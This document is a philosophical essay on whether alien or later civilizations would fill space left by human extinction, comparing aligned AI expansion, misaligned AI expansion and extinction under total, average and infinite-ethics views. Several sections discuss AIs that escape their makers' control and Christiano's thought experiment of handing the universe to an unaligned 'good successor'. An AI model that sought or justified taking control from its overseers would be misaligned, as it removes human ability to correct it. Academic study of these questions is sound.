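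But the conditional probability is a poor target if taken literally. A plan that made extinction 99% likely and aligned expansion 1% likely would score 100%, because everything that expanded would be aligned, yet its average value would be about 0.43. A plan that gave a 90% chance of aligned expansion and a 10% chance of misaligned expansion would score 90% but have an average value of 0.91. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and adding up the results is safer.

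Riché also suggests trying to make a misaligned AI less likely to spread, for example by giving early AI systems an active desire not to settle space. Developers could remove the desire later if they could still correct the AI. In the first example, each percentage point moved from misaligned expansion to no expansion gains 0.32 of a point. This wouldn't require the people on Earth to die, since an AI that stayed at home with them would leave just as much room for others. However, the same training would lose value if s × a is lower than q, so whether it helps depends on the neighbours.

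How much this affects work on AI depends on what AI catastrophes look like. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a 2025 debate on existential choices thought that AI risk is almost entirely about the value of futures in which some intelligence from Earth survives, even if every human dies. On that view, the extinction of all intelligence from Earth is mainly a risk from war. Riché considers the possibility that an early AI could destroy humanity before it could keep itself running. Preventing such a disaster would be more like preventing a nuclear war than preventing misaligned expansion.

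### Late arrivals and a second species on Earth

Other civilizations might arrive billions of years after ships from Earth would have, and find less to use. Riché estimates that the delay ranges from zero, near the border between two civilizations, to 40 billion years or more. Stars like the Sun would burn out in that time, but red dwarfs would still be shining.

Riché guesses that an average of 6% of the resources would decay, based on a 30% chance that the delay matters and a 20% loss if it does. The other 70% covers cases where the most useful resource barely decays, such as loose hydrogen or dark matter, and cases where a new species on Earth shortens the delay. This decay lowers the recovered share from 84% to 79%. All the inputs are speculative, and nobody knows how to use dark matter. But in the first row of the table, decay would have to destroy 76% of the resources before extinction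 fell to the level of a misaligned AI worth 0.1.

A second intelligent species could greatly increase the recovered share. Riché quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably put a 90% probability on another technologically capable species evolving if *Homo sapiens* died out. MacAskill gave the same figure for the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the star systems we would have settled. If these outcomes were independent, there would be a 1% chance that the space stayed empty.

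A species that replaced humans and settled space would, strictly speaking, be a successor from Earth, but anyone deciding how hard to work on preventing human extinction has to consider it. This possibility doesn't depend on aliens or decision theory. If there were a 90% chance of a replacement, and it took a billion years, losing about 20% of the reachable volume, the expected recovery would be 72% of that volume.

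The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the hard-steps model if the evolution of humans was one of the hard steps. If that step takes 100 billion years on average, the chance of it happening again in Earth's remaining 1.1 billion habitable years is about 1%. If Mills and colleagues are right that intelligence mainly had to wait for oxygen, the chance could be far higher, since the oxygen is already here. The chance also depends on what killed us, because a pandemic that affected only humans would leave the other primates alive, while a disaster that destroyed most complex life would set evolution back much further.

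In a reply to MacAskill that Riché also quotes, Ord said we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. He still found it quite plausible that we aren't, and he thought some of the ways several civilizations might interact were worth analysing.

### Parfit, Singer and aliens

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because killing the last 1% also prevents all future generations. Peter Singer, another philosopher, has argued that a being's interests matter regardless of its species. In 2022 Maxwell Tabarrok combined the two views with the possibility of aliens. If beings elsewhere matter as much as we do and would settle the space we would have settled, the larger war would not prevent all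 future generations, and Parfit's reason for treating it as so much worse seems to disappear.

Tabarrok concluded that if we find evidence that intelligent life is common, people with these views should put less effort into shielding humanity from every existential risk and more into "taking higher volatility paths into the future", as quoted by Riché. Suppose a cautious policy gives a 90% chance of a future worth 0.6 and a 10% chance of extinction, while a bold one gives a 50% chance of a future worth 1 and a 50% chance of extinction. In an empty universe, extinction is worth 0, so the cautious policy is better, by 0.54 to 0.50. If extinction is worth 0.42 because aliens would settle space instead, the bold policy is better, by 0.71 to about 0.58.

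This supports taking more risk for a better future, but the difference between Parfit's two wars is still large. Bostrom's lower estimate for the entire future was 10³⁵ human lives. If others recovered 84% of that, the larger war would still mean a net loss of 1.6 × 10³⁴ lives, compared with about 8 × 10⁹ deaths in the smaller one. The difference between peace and the smaller war would be greater only if others replaced all but about one part in 10²⁵ of the future we lost. Competition could reduce the future available to Earth's civilization a thousandfold without changing this conclusion.

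The argument depends on impartiality between species and civilizations. If you gave value created by other civilizations a tenth of the weight of value created by humanity's descendants, the 0.42 for extinction would become 0.042. Extinction would then again be worse than the misaligned AI in the first example, provided you counted the AI's creations in full. If you cared mainly about people alive today, the recovered share would hardly matter, because no later civilization could bring them back. Work on nuclear war and pandemics would keep all its value for them.

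### Events that erase the difference we make

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), Tarsney asks how long the effects of preventing extinction would last. An *exogenous nullifying event* would end those effects by putting the world in the same state whether or not the original effort succeeded. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique, give the example of someone who works to prevent nuclear war. An asteroid might later destroy civilization anyway, or humans might die out and another intelligent species evolve. In both cases, the work stops making a difference. The arrival of aliens is like the second case, because another intelligent species takes humanity's place.

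Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with giving it directly to people in extreme poverty. The value of reducing the risk is

Δ · ∫₀ᵀ [v₀ + v₁·N(ut)] · e^(−rt) dt,

where time starts 1,000 years from now and T is when the last stars burn out. Δ is the increase in the chance that civilization survives the first 1,000 years, v₀ is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, v₁ is the yearly value of each settled star, and N(ut) is the number of stars within reach at speed u. The rate of nullifying events is r, so e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t.

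Tarsney chose cautious values. If all human labour for 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, $1 million would buy two trillionths of that labour, so Δ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The preprint gives these results:

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Value of reducing the risk, compared with cash transfers |
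|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00115 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 111,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 158 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.13 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 14.6 trillion |

The number of stars within reach grows roughly as t³, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so a tenfold increase in r can cut the value by a factor of up to 10,000. The two options are equal when r is about 0.000182 a year. The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) uses a more effective health programme as the alternative, so r has to be below about 0.000135 a year.

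Tarsney thinks it plausible that replacement civilizations, from Earth or elsewhere, appear no more than once in a million years. At that rate, reducing existential risk is still worth 158 million times as much as the cash transfers. Later catastrophes threaten the argument more, since Tarsney allows for as many as one a century. Friedman and colleagues object that the model assumes the effort's effect lasts for the first 1,000 years, which is what a sceptic is most likely to doubt.

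Aliens who arrive after an extinction can erase the benefit of preventing it, but they don't erase the benefit of alignment in the same way. If something from Earth already holds the space when they arrive, it still matters whether its values are good. In Tarsney's terms, alien arrivals add to r for work on preventing extinction but not for work on alignment, unless the aliens conquer the space.

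Suppose catastrophes happen once in 100 million years, and arrivals bring the total to one event in 10 million. By the table's figures, preventing extinction would then be about 2,800 times less valuable, compared with six times less in Riché's estimate. Most of that gap comes from how the model treats arrivals. One civilization appearing anywhere within reach immediately cancels the whole benefit of preventing extinction, even if it would need hundreds of millions of years to settle the space we left. The model also lets Earth's civilization keep growing without ever meeting a border. In the published version, Tarsney warns that the model omits effects that would be significant when comparing two longtermist projects, such as the expansion of space. Riché's smaller factor is more credible for such comparisons because it considers who would eventually hold the same space.

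## Would other civilizations use space better or worse than ours?

Astronomers can help estimate s, the share of our space that other civilizations would recover, but they have found no evidence about a, the value those civilizations would create with each unit of it. We know of only one technological civilization, our own, and it hasn't settled space yet.

*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (Buhler, 2023) argues that researchers have neglected this question and that it is no harder than modelling how aliens spread. One reader objected that a superintelligence from Earth would be far better than us at working out what aliens want. That is a good reason to postpone plans for meeting them, but people have to decide now how much to spend on preventing extinction.

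### Expecting to be average

Charlie Guthmann pointed out in 2022 that if we care less about extinction because aliens would replace us, we are assuming they would use resources as well as we would. Guthmann provisionally accepted this assumption because nobody has good evidence that humanity is better or worse than the average expanding civilization.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* (Riché 2025) defends the same starting point. To move away from it, we would have to know both that humanity has some unusual trait and that this trait predicts what our descendants will do with galaxies. Suppose humans are one standard deviation more compassionate than the average species that founds a space-faring civilization, but the correlation between founders' compassion and the value their civilization creates is only 0.1. We should then expect our civilization to be only a tenth of a standard deviation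 better than average.

Riché also argues that founders resemble each other more than we might think. On Earth, perhaps 10 to 10,000 people will shape whatever expands from here, and they will have won a long series of contests between species, regions, countries and companies. Physical conditions also limit the range of possible founders. A planet that is too small loses its atmosphere, and strong gravity on a large one may rule out animals big enough to have large brains.

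These constraints mostly concern ability. The size of a planet affects whether anyone there can build a spacecraft, but we can infer little from it about how they would treat digital minds. Even competition between countries allows very different values to succeed. In 1940, for example, the leading industrial powers included a liberal democracy, a communist dictatorship and Nazi Germany. Riché's argument from ignorance is stronger than the argument from similarity.

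If we are average, a equals the average value of whatever would expand from Earth, which is lower than the value of aligned expansion. With an even chance of alignment and a misaligned AI worth 0.1, a is 0.55. If s is 0.84, extinction is then worth 0.46, more than the misaligned AI. Studies of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait, could support or weaken the view that we are average by showing whether concern for others evolves repeatedly. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who wrote with Peter Todd in 2017 about the likely minds of extraterrestrials, notes that there are many cases of convergence in biology but few in history.

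### Selection for expansion

Some values are better suited to expansion than others. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) compares agents who want to spread for its own sake with agents who dislike polluting space. The first group will usually end up with more territory, so their values should be more common in the largest civilizations than in civilizations in general.

This selection could be very strong inside a civilization. Suppose two factions compete for the same frontier, and one multiplies 1% less per generation because it devotes some resources to its members' welfare. After 1,000 generations, it will have shrunk relative to its rival by a factor of about 23,000. Selection between civilizations is much weaker, because a civilization that expands 1% more slowly than another settles only about 3% less volume in the same time. If an AI fixed a civilization's values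 early on, only the selection between civilizations would remain.

Even inside a civilization, selection might have little effect. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill space with happy lives would expand nearly as fast as agents who want only to expand, because they could take the space first and use it for happy lives later. And if near-light-speed travel takes few resources, moderately keen expanders could keep up with the keenest. The danger is greater if some step towards advanced technology requires minds that suffer, since anyone who refused to take that step would lose to those who didn't care about the suffering.

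Selection for expansion favours indifference to anything that slows expansion, not cruelty for its own sake, so a would probably be small, and its sign would depend on whether the minds doing the work enjoyed their lives. The same pressure would act on our own descendants, so it gives us little reason to prefer them to aliens. But if people on Earth fixed good values early, aligned expansion would keep its value of 1 while a fell. It would help to know how much energy fast travel takes, and whether developers can keep an AI's goals stable through further training.

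### How much of what we value is human?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) judge futures by the moral preferences we would have after ideal reflection. They think these preferences probably depend in part on human culture and brains, so our descendants would share more of them than aliens would. Several readers of a draft disagreed, and expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specifically human.

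If Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right, *a* is less than 1. But aliens are still unlikely to want the opposite of what we want, because preferences can be unrelated to ours in vastly more ways than they can be exactly opposed. *a* would therefore be close to zero, except that aliens who didn't care about other minds might create huge numbers of them as tools, and those minds could be happy or miserable.

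The estimate also depends on how complicated value is. For someone who cares only about happiness, happy aliens are enough. Others think a good future also needs things like friendship, knowledge and freedom, all together. If there were five such requirements, and aliens had an independent 30% chance of meeting each, they would meet all five only 0.24% of the time. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argued that a bad outcome doesn't require several things at once, since intense pain is bad by itself. Someone who accepts both claims could expect a to be negative even if aliens were no crueller than we are. But that person should also be pessimistic about most futures run by humans, who disagree about values too.

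Evidence about how cooperation evolves might help us compare other civilizations with ours. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, thinks a random alien species would probably be less compassionate than humans, though on Earth bonobos might have done better than us and chimpanzees worse. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species must cooperate to settle space. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule, or loyalty that doesn't extend to outsiders, could also stop a species from fighting itself. DiGiovanni finds evidence on both sides in humans. We have extended moral concern from our tribes to strangers and some animals, but we have also built factory farms and are unusually prone to planned aggression for primates.

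### Optimists and pessimists about humanity

Brauner and Grosse-Holz work out how this affects the value of preventing extinction. Suppose expansion by our descendants would create an amount G of good and H of harm. Other civilizations would have a ratio of good to harm r times as high as ours, and would create k times as much good and harm in total, where r and k are between 0 and 1. The net value of their expansion is

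k(G + H) · (rG − H) / (rG + H).

To find the value of preventing extinction, multiply this by the recovered share and subtract the result from G − H. With r at 0.5, k at 0.8 and a recovered share of 0.84, an optimist and a pessimist about humanity get these results:

| | Good (G) | Harm (H) | Value of preventing extinction if nobody else comes | Value if others come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.46 |
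| Pessimist | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.08 |

The optimist now values survival somewhat less, while the pessimist barely regards it as bad. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance now values survival at 0.69 instead of 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that people who are unsure about humanity should favour preventing extinction more once they take other civilizations into account.

This conclusion depends on their assumption that others would be worse than us. If r and k are both 1, as they would be if we were average, the last column becomes 0.32 and −0.32, and the undecided person stays at 0. DiGiovanni notes that a pessimist should support preventing extinction only if the others would be more than 1/s times as bad as us, which is 1.19 here. In the table they are 1.14 times as bad, so the pessimist's figure is still just below zero.

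### Could capable reasoners agree?

If any capable reasoner can find the answers to moral questions, it may matter little which species a civilization came from. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people can achieve an outcome that would be very unlikely by chance if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to fly. Natural selection also produced wings more than once.

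However, a civilization with mistaken values might spread just as far as one with correct values, whereas a badly designed aeroplane crashes whatever its designer believes. Buhler sees no reason to think that values in line with a moral truth would be more competitive. Civilizations would also have to find that truth before their values were fixed, and then care enough to act on it.

If they all did so, a would be close to 1. But a misaligned AI could presumably reason at least as well as an alien, so its q should be close to 1 too. Misaligned expansion would then be better than extinction (1 versus 0.84), because extinction would leave some space unused. Extinction would be better if agreement depends on something that social animals share and AIs lack, because a would still be near 1 but q could be near zero.

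Researchers could look for convergence by training AI systems in very different ways and comparing the moral views they reach after long reflection. Agreement would be only weak evidence if all the systems had learned from human writing.

### Alien civilizations compared with an AI from Earth

Many of the expanders who would replace us may be AIs that escaped their makers' control. Let f be the fraction of alien-settled space that such AIs hold, and g the value per unit where the makers' values survive. If runaway AIs everywhere create the same value per unit, q, then

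a = (1 − f)g + fq.

With s at 0.84, extinction is better than misaligned expansion from Earth only if g exceeds these values:

| Share of alien space held by runaway AIs (f) | Needed if q = 0.1 | Needed if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 1.45 |

If runaway AIs create little value, a small share of decent civilizations is enough to make extinction the better outcome. If runaway AIs create half as much value as an aligned civilization and hold 90% of the space, the remaining civilizations would have to do 45% better than aligned expansion from Earth for extinction to be better.

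Runaway AIs don't necessarily lower the average. An AI that fills its territory with unfeeling equipment brings the average closer to zero, which is an improvement if its makers would have created mostly suffering. A commenter on Buhler's post expected misaligned AIs to have values closer to random than their makers' values, which would undo much of evolution's selection. The number of runaway AIs depends on how difficult alignment is, and on whether civilizations that find it too difficult decide not to build a superintelligence.

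But AI training may produce values that are far from random. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect almost no value from such AIs because they imagine a paperclip maximizer, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An AI that learned from human writing might have more in common with us than aliens do, even if its training went wrong. Anyone who thinks value is largely human should therefore expect more from a misaligned AI built on Earth than from one built by aliens. We could learn more by studying how trained systems behave when they depart from their developers' intentions, especially whether they pursue recognisably human aims or something as empty as a high score.

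### Christiano's good successors

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when it would be reasonable to hand the universe to an unaligned AI. He called an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. On a scale where a future under an aligned AI is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9 if no one else would settle space, so a future under a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. If extinction is instead worth 0.42 because others would settle the space, the gamble is worth 0.942, and a future under a good successor has to be worth more than that.

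Christiano's rough guess was that an unaligned AI would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though more thought might change this to zero or to more than 90%. If q is 0.25 and s is 0.84, extinction is better than misaligned expansion whenever a is above 0.30. The guess is too uncertain to settle the comparison, but it shows that extinction could be better even if aliens achieved fairly little.

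An AI's preferences matter more for the distant future than whether it is conscious. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still do nothing good with a galaxy. Christiano thought comparing AIs to our children was no more accurate than comparing them to corporations, and he imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit. Companies could also make such an AI very likeable, so our sympathy for it would be a poor guide to how well it would use space.

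Christiano also argued that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, using a deliberately implausible plan. People would evolve a civilization inside a computer and test whether it would hand its own world to a similar simulated civilization rather than accept a 10% risk of extinction. If it passed, they would give it control of the real world. If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap worlds and avoid the risk, and the tests would exclude selfish civilizations. If only a tenth of simulated civilizations passed, people would need to simulate about ten, on average, to find one. The plan is more attractive if we are in effect also choosing for similar civilizations, and it assumes that nobody can fake the test. Christiano still preferred an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking about what they wanted, and treated a good unaligned successor as a plan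 B.

### If preventing suffering comes first

In the calculations so far, happiness can make up for suffering. Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, and some hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. On such a view, both *a* and the value of aligned expansion could be negative.

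Expansion from Earth could still be an improvement if it kept out others who would do worse. Suppose our descendants would settle 100 units of space and create a value of −10 in each. Without them, others would settle 84 of those units and create −15 in each. Replacing the others gains 5 in each of the 84 units, or 420. Settling the 16 units that would have stayed empty loses 160, so the overall gain is 260. If the others would create −11 in each unit instead, replacing them gains only 84, and expansion from Earth makes things worse by 76.

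An AI that filled all 100 units with unfeeling machinery would do better still, because it would create no suffering and would keep out civilizations that would create some. In the −15 case, its value would be 0, compared with −1,000 for our descendants and −1,260 for extinction. But a real misaligned AI might create suffering minds as workers if pain helped control them. DiGiovanni thought, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

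DiGiovanni nevertheless opposed any attempt to increase the risk of extinction, arguing that it would betray people with other values, might cause catastrophes short of extinction, and would discredit the effort to reduce suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay recommends trying to make any future in space more humane, which would help whether or not other civilizations are worse than ours.

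## Do distant populations change how outcomes on Earth compare?

Most other civilizations may be too far away ever to meet us or settle space that we leave empty. On the total view, their existence doesn't change how outcomes on Earth compare, but on some other theories it can change which outcome is better, even though we can never affect them.

### Lives that exist whatever we do

The *background population*, Z, is the people and animals who will exist whatever you choose, and X and Y are the populations that two options would add to it. A theory of value is *separable* if X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y, so you can ignore Z when you choose. Total utilitarianism is separable because Z adds the same amount to both totals, but average utilitarianism, which averages over everyone who ever lives, is not.

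Suppose you can add a billion lives at welfare 5, on a scale where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. If the world would otherwise be empty, and an empty world counts as 0, the new lives raise both total and average welfare. Now suppose a trillion aliens live at welfare 8 in galaxies unreachable from Earth. The new lives still raise the total by 5 billion, but they lower the average from 8 to about 7.997. An average utilitarian should now prefer not to create them, even though they are as good as before for those who live them and the aliens never hear of them.

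### When averaging turns into adding

If the background has an average welfare of c, adding |X| lives with an average welfare of x changes the world's average by

|X|(x − c) / (|X| + |Z|).

When Z is vast, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the options differ only in the numerator. Ranking them by the numerator is *critical-level utilitarianism*, which adds up how far each life is above or below a fixed level, here c. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that average utilitarianism converges on this additive theory as the background grows. Write V(X) for |X|(x − c). If V(X) is greater than V(Y), average utilitarianism also ranks X above Y once

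|Z| > [ |X|·V(Y) − |Y|·V(X) ] / [ V(X) − V(Y) ].

For example, suppose aligned expansion would create 1,000 trillion lives at welfare 5. Misaligned expansion would create only 10 trillion, at welfare 7, because the AI would keep a few contented minds and fill the rest of its space with unfeeling machinery. If nobody else ever existed, average utilitarians would prefer the misaligned AI, since average welfare would be 7 rather than 5. But average utilitarians would prefer aligned expansion, as total utilitarians do, if more than about 4.1 trillion other lives existed at welfare 0.

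The table gives the scores, in trillions, when the background is very large. It leaves out anyone who would settle space in our place.

| Theory and background | Aligned expansion | Misaligned expansion | Extinction without a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, any background | 5,000 | 70 | 0 |
| Average utilitarianism, c = 0 | 5,000 | 70 | 0 |
| Average utilitarianism, c = 6 | −1,000 | 10 | 0 |
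| Average utilitarianism, c = 8 | −3,000 | −10 | 0 |

Aligned expansion drops from first to last when the aliens live better than our descendants would. A misaligned AI that instead created 1,000 trillion minds at welfare 1 would rank second if c was below 1 and last if c was above 1. If c was 8, even an AI that created 10 trillion miserable lives at welfare −10 would score −180 and rank above aligned expansion.

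Adding lives is better than adding none whenever their average welfare is above that of the background population, whatever the size of that population. The size does affect how much the difference between adding lives and adding none counts against other goods, and how options that create different numbers of lives compare.

### Which theories converge, and on what

The convergence results assume that populations are finite and that some feature of the background population stays fixed as it grows. For average utilitarianism, that feature is average welfare. It is also average welfare for variable-value views, on which extra lives count for less as a population grows. How large the background must be depends on the options being compared. Variable-value views converge on the same critical level as average utilitarianism, but no background size is large enough for all of them, because they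 can behave like total utilitarianism up to any population size.

For theories that penalise inequality, Tarsney and Thomas hold the whole distribution of welfare fixed. Many of these theories converge on prioritarianism, which adds up lives but gives more weight to gains for the worse off. One of them takes total welfare and subtracts, for each person, a fraction α of the average welfare gap between two people. If α is 0.4 and everyone in a huge alien population has welfare 8, each of our descendants at welfare 5 adds 5 − 2 × 0.4 × 3, or 2.6, because the gap counts once for the newcomer and once for the aliens. A mind at welfare 1 adds 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 7, or −4.6. In an otherwise empty universe, both would add value. With the aliens included, aligned expansion still ranks first, but a misaligned AI that creates minds at welfare 1 falls from second place to last, behind extinction.

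Geometric rank-discounting is an exception. It multiplies the welfare of the worst-off person by β, the next worst-off by β², and so on, where β is less than 1. If enough people already exist at welfare level 100, it counts adding two people at 99 as better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks above everyone at 100 and so gets almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas find some of its implications crazy.

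### How large is the real background?

Even without aliens, the background population is large. At least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time, and if a tenth of them die each year, 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the dinosaurs died out. The same method gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. If we weight animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for much less than a person, the total is still about 10¹³, compared with 10¹⁰ people today.

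Tarsney and Thomas calculate how this affects an average utilitarian's concern about extinction. They ask how much the risk of a catastrophe would have to fall to justify a 2% cut in everyone's present welfare. They assume that 10¹⁰ people live now at welfare 1, and that 10¹⁷ future people would live at welfare 2 if we avoided the catastrophe. They set the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the average welfare of the background population at 0.

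| Background population | Fall in risk that justifies the cut |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| 10¹³ | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |

The last figure is almost exactly the critical-level answer. So average utilitarians may have nearly as much reason as total utilitarians to prevent extinction, even though they seem to have little reason to care how many people the future holds. If Earth's civilization could produce 10⁵² lives in space, past animals would be far too few to make the average and critical-level answers fully converge, but the populations of other civilizations could be large enough. The whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach, so if similar civilizations are spread through it, more than 99% of them are background.

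The direction of this concern still depends on c. If small wild animals dominate the background, c is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, because most of them die young. Average utilitarians then rank the three outcomes much as total utilitarians do. If advanced civilizations dominate, nobody knows c, but if we assume that we are typical, as Riché defends, we can guess that it lies between our own good and bad outcomes. For example, if half the expanders created lives at welfare 5 and the other half created equally many at 1, c would be 3. Aligned expansion would then raise the average and misaligned expansion would lower it, so extinction would move into second place. In practice, average utilitarians give such crowded worlds less weight because they wager on being alone.

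### Should ethics wait for news from Egypt?

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, so whether a couple should have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) extends the objection to aliens too distant to communicate with in a human lifetime. If a telescope revealed that such aliens were very happy, average utilitarianism could imply that humanity's survival would be bad rather than good, even though nothing about our own future had changed.

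Defenders of averaging can reply that future lives matter collectively. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds it plausible that future generations should live well, but not that an extra unexceptional life has value of its own. Grill's theory averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in the same year and then adds up the yearly averages. The welfare of ancient Egyptians therefore no longer affects how future outcomes compare, and a long future is better than a short one. Grill accepts that if the population in 2207 were twice as large as expected, a benefit to one person born that year would be worth half as much.

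Under Grill's theory, aliens can make extinction better than aligned expansion again. In an otherwise empty universe, each further year in which people are born at welfare 5 adds 5. But if a thousand times as many aliens are born at welfare 8 in the same year, the year is worth 8 without us and slightly less with us. Tarsney and colleagues add that, because of relativity, there is no objective fact about which births in distant galaxies happen in the same year as ours. They also show that under Grill's theory, a change that harms everyone can count as an improvement. Suppose two people at welfare 21 and 31 are born in one period, and one person at 11 is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare is 1 lower, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

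Another reply is to count only people in your causal future, the part of the universe your actions could reach. This excludes both ancient Egypt and unreachable aliens, but it can create conflict between two people who hold the same theory. Suppose Ann can create either a life at 0, which will end before Bob acts, or a life at −1, which will not end before then. Bob will then create either three lives at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the life at 0, Bob ignores it and creates the single life at 6, so Ann gets an average of 3. If she creates the life at −1, Bob creates three lives at 5 to offset its effect on the average, and Ann gets 3.5. Ann therefore creates the worse life, although both would prefer the life at 0 followed by three at 5.

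Some theories that violate separability avoid the objection more easily. For example, a theory might count inequality only between people who trade with each other or share a political community. Tarsney and colleagues accept that this isn't implausible in the way that making our choices depend on Egyptology is. On such a theory, unreachable aliens would not change the ranking of outcomes on Earth.

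Many people give up separability to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which follows from total utilitarianism: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. But convergence weakens this motive. If there is a large background population at welfare 0, average utilitarians should also prefer adding the enormous, barely happy population to adding the very happy one. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy exploiting this by creating vast numbers of small animals with bland lives and sending us the evidence, so that average utilitarians here start to act like total utilitarians. They don't think this refutes averaging, since most agents are open to some kind of exploitation. Averaging's dependence on unreachable strangers seems a more serious fault, and it is a good reason to prefer a separable theory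 when ranking outcomes on Earth.

### If the universe is infinite

Total utilitarians can't rank outcomes by total welfare in an infinite universe, even though separability seems to let them ignore distant populations. If space goes on for ever, it probably contains infinitely many planets and therefore infinitely many happy and unhappy people. Adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity doesn't change it. Since we can do only a finite amount of good or harm, causing another holocaust and preventing one would leave the world equally good, a result that Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls *infinitarian paralysis*. By the same reasoning, aligned expansion, misaligned expansion and extinction would all be equally good.

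Any probability above zero that the universe is infinite makes expected total welfare infinite or undefined for every option. Average utilitarianism can't compare the options either, because a finite change can't move the average of an infinite population. Such a population may not even have a single average. If infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have welfare −1, you can list them alternately and get an average of 0, or list two happy people for each unhappy one and get 1/3.

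One repair is to discount welfare that is far away in time and space. At 1% a year, a life in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 of a life now, and 10³⁵ lives in 10,000 years count for less than one life now. Extinction and a misaligned AI that kills everyone would then be almost equally bad, whatever the AI did with the galaxies, and aligned expansion would rank first mainly because people alive today would survive. But discounting gives up impartiality. Parfit pointed out that nobody would defend caring less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard of distance, and he thought a discount for time was no better justified. Discounting can also fail to make the total finite, since value might grow with distance faster than the discount shrinks it.

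Another fix compares the total value of worlds over larger and larger regions. Suppose one world has values of 3, 2, 3, 2, repeating forever in both directions, and another has 4, 0, 4, 0. Neither world is better at every location, but the first counts as better because any long enough stretch of it contains more value. This method ranks outcomes on Earth in the usual order, because their total values differ by the same finite amount in every region large enough to contain all our effects.

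One drawback of the rule is that it matters where people are. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms, where happy guests occupy two of every three. The manager could move guests around so that happy ones occupy only one room in three, and the hotel would count as worse although nobody's welfare had changed. The rule also ranks worlds without measuring how much better one is than another, which we need to know to weigh risks. The average value per unit of space and time gives a number, but no finite change alters it, so the three outcomes tie again.

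Bostrom also tries *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. He represents a world by its running totals of value, so 1, 1, 1, 1, … becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, … becomes 1, 4, 5, 6, …, which is larger by 2 from the second total onward. This preserves finite differences and works with probabilities. But if a world's running totals repeat 1, −1, 0 for ever, an arbitrary mathematical choice determines whether it ranks as better than, worse than or equal to a world of zeros.

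### Counting only the differences

The most modest repair is to find the difference in value at each place and then add up the differences, a rule that Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) call Sum of Differences in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. For example, one world might have values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on for ever, and another 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. Both totals are infinite, but subtracting the second world's values from the first's gives −1, 1, 1 and then zeros, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. A similar rule for risky choices adds up how each option changes the probability of each value at each place. If we can predictably affect only a finite region, everything outside it cancels, and the three outcomes keep the order they have on the total view.

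This rule conflicts with a natural idea of impartiality, that only the number of people at each level of welfare matters. Suppose there is one person at every whole number, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 1, there is still exactly one person at each number, so this idea implies that nothing has improved, although everyone is better off. Almost all writers on infinite ethics give up this form of impartiality, and they seem right to do so.

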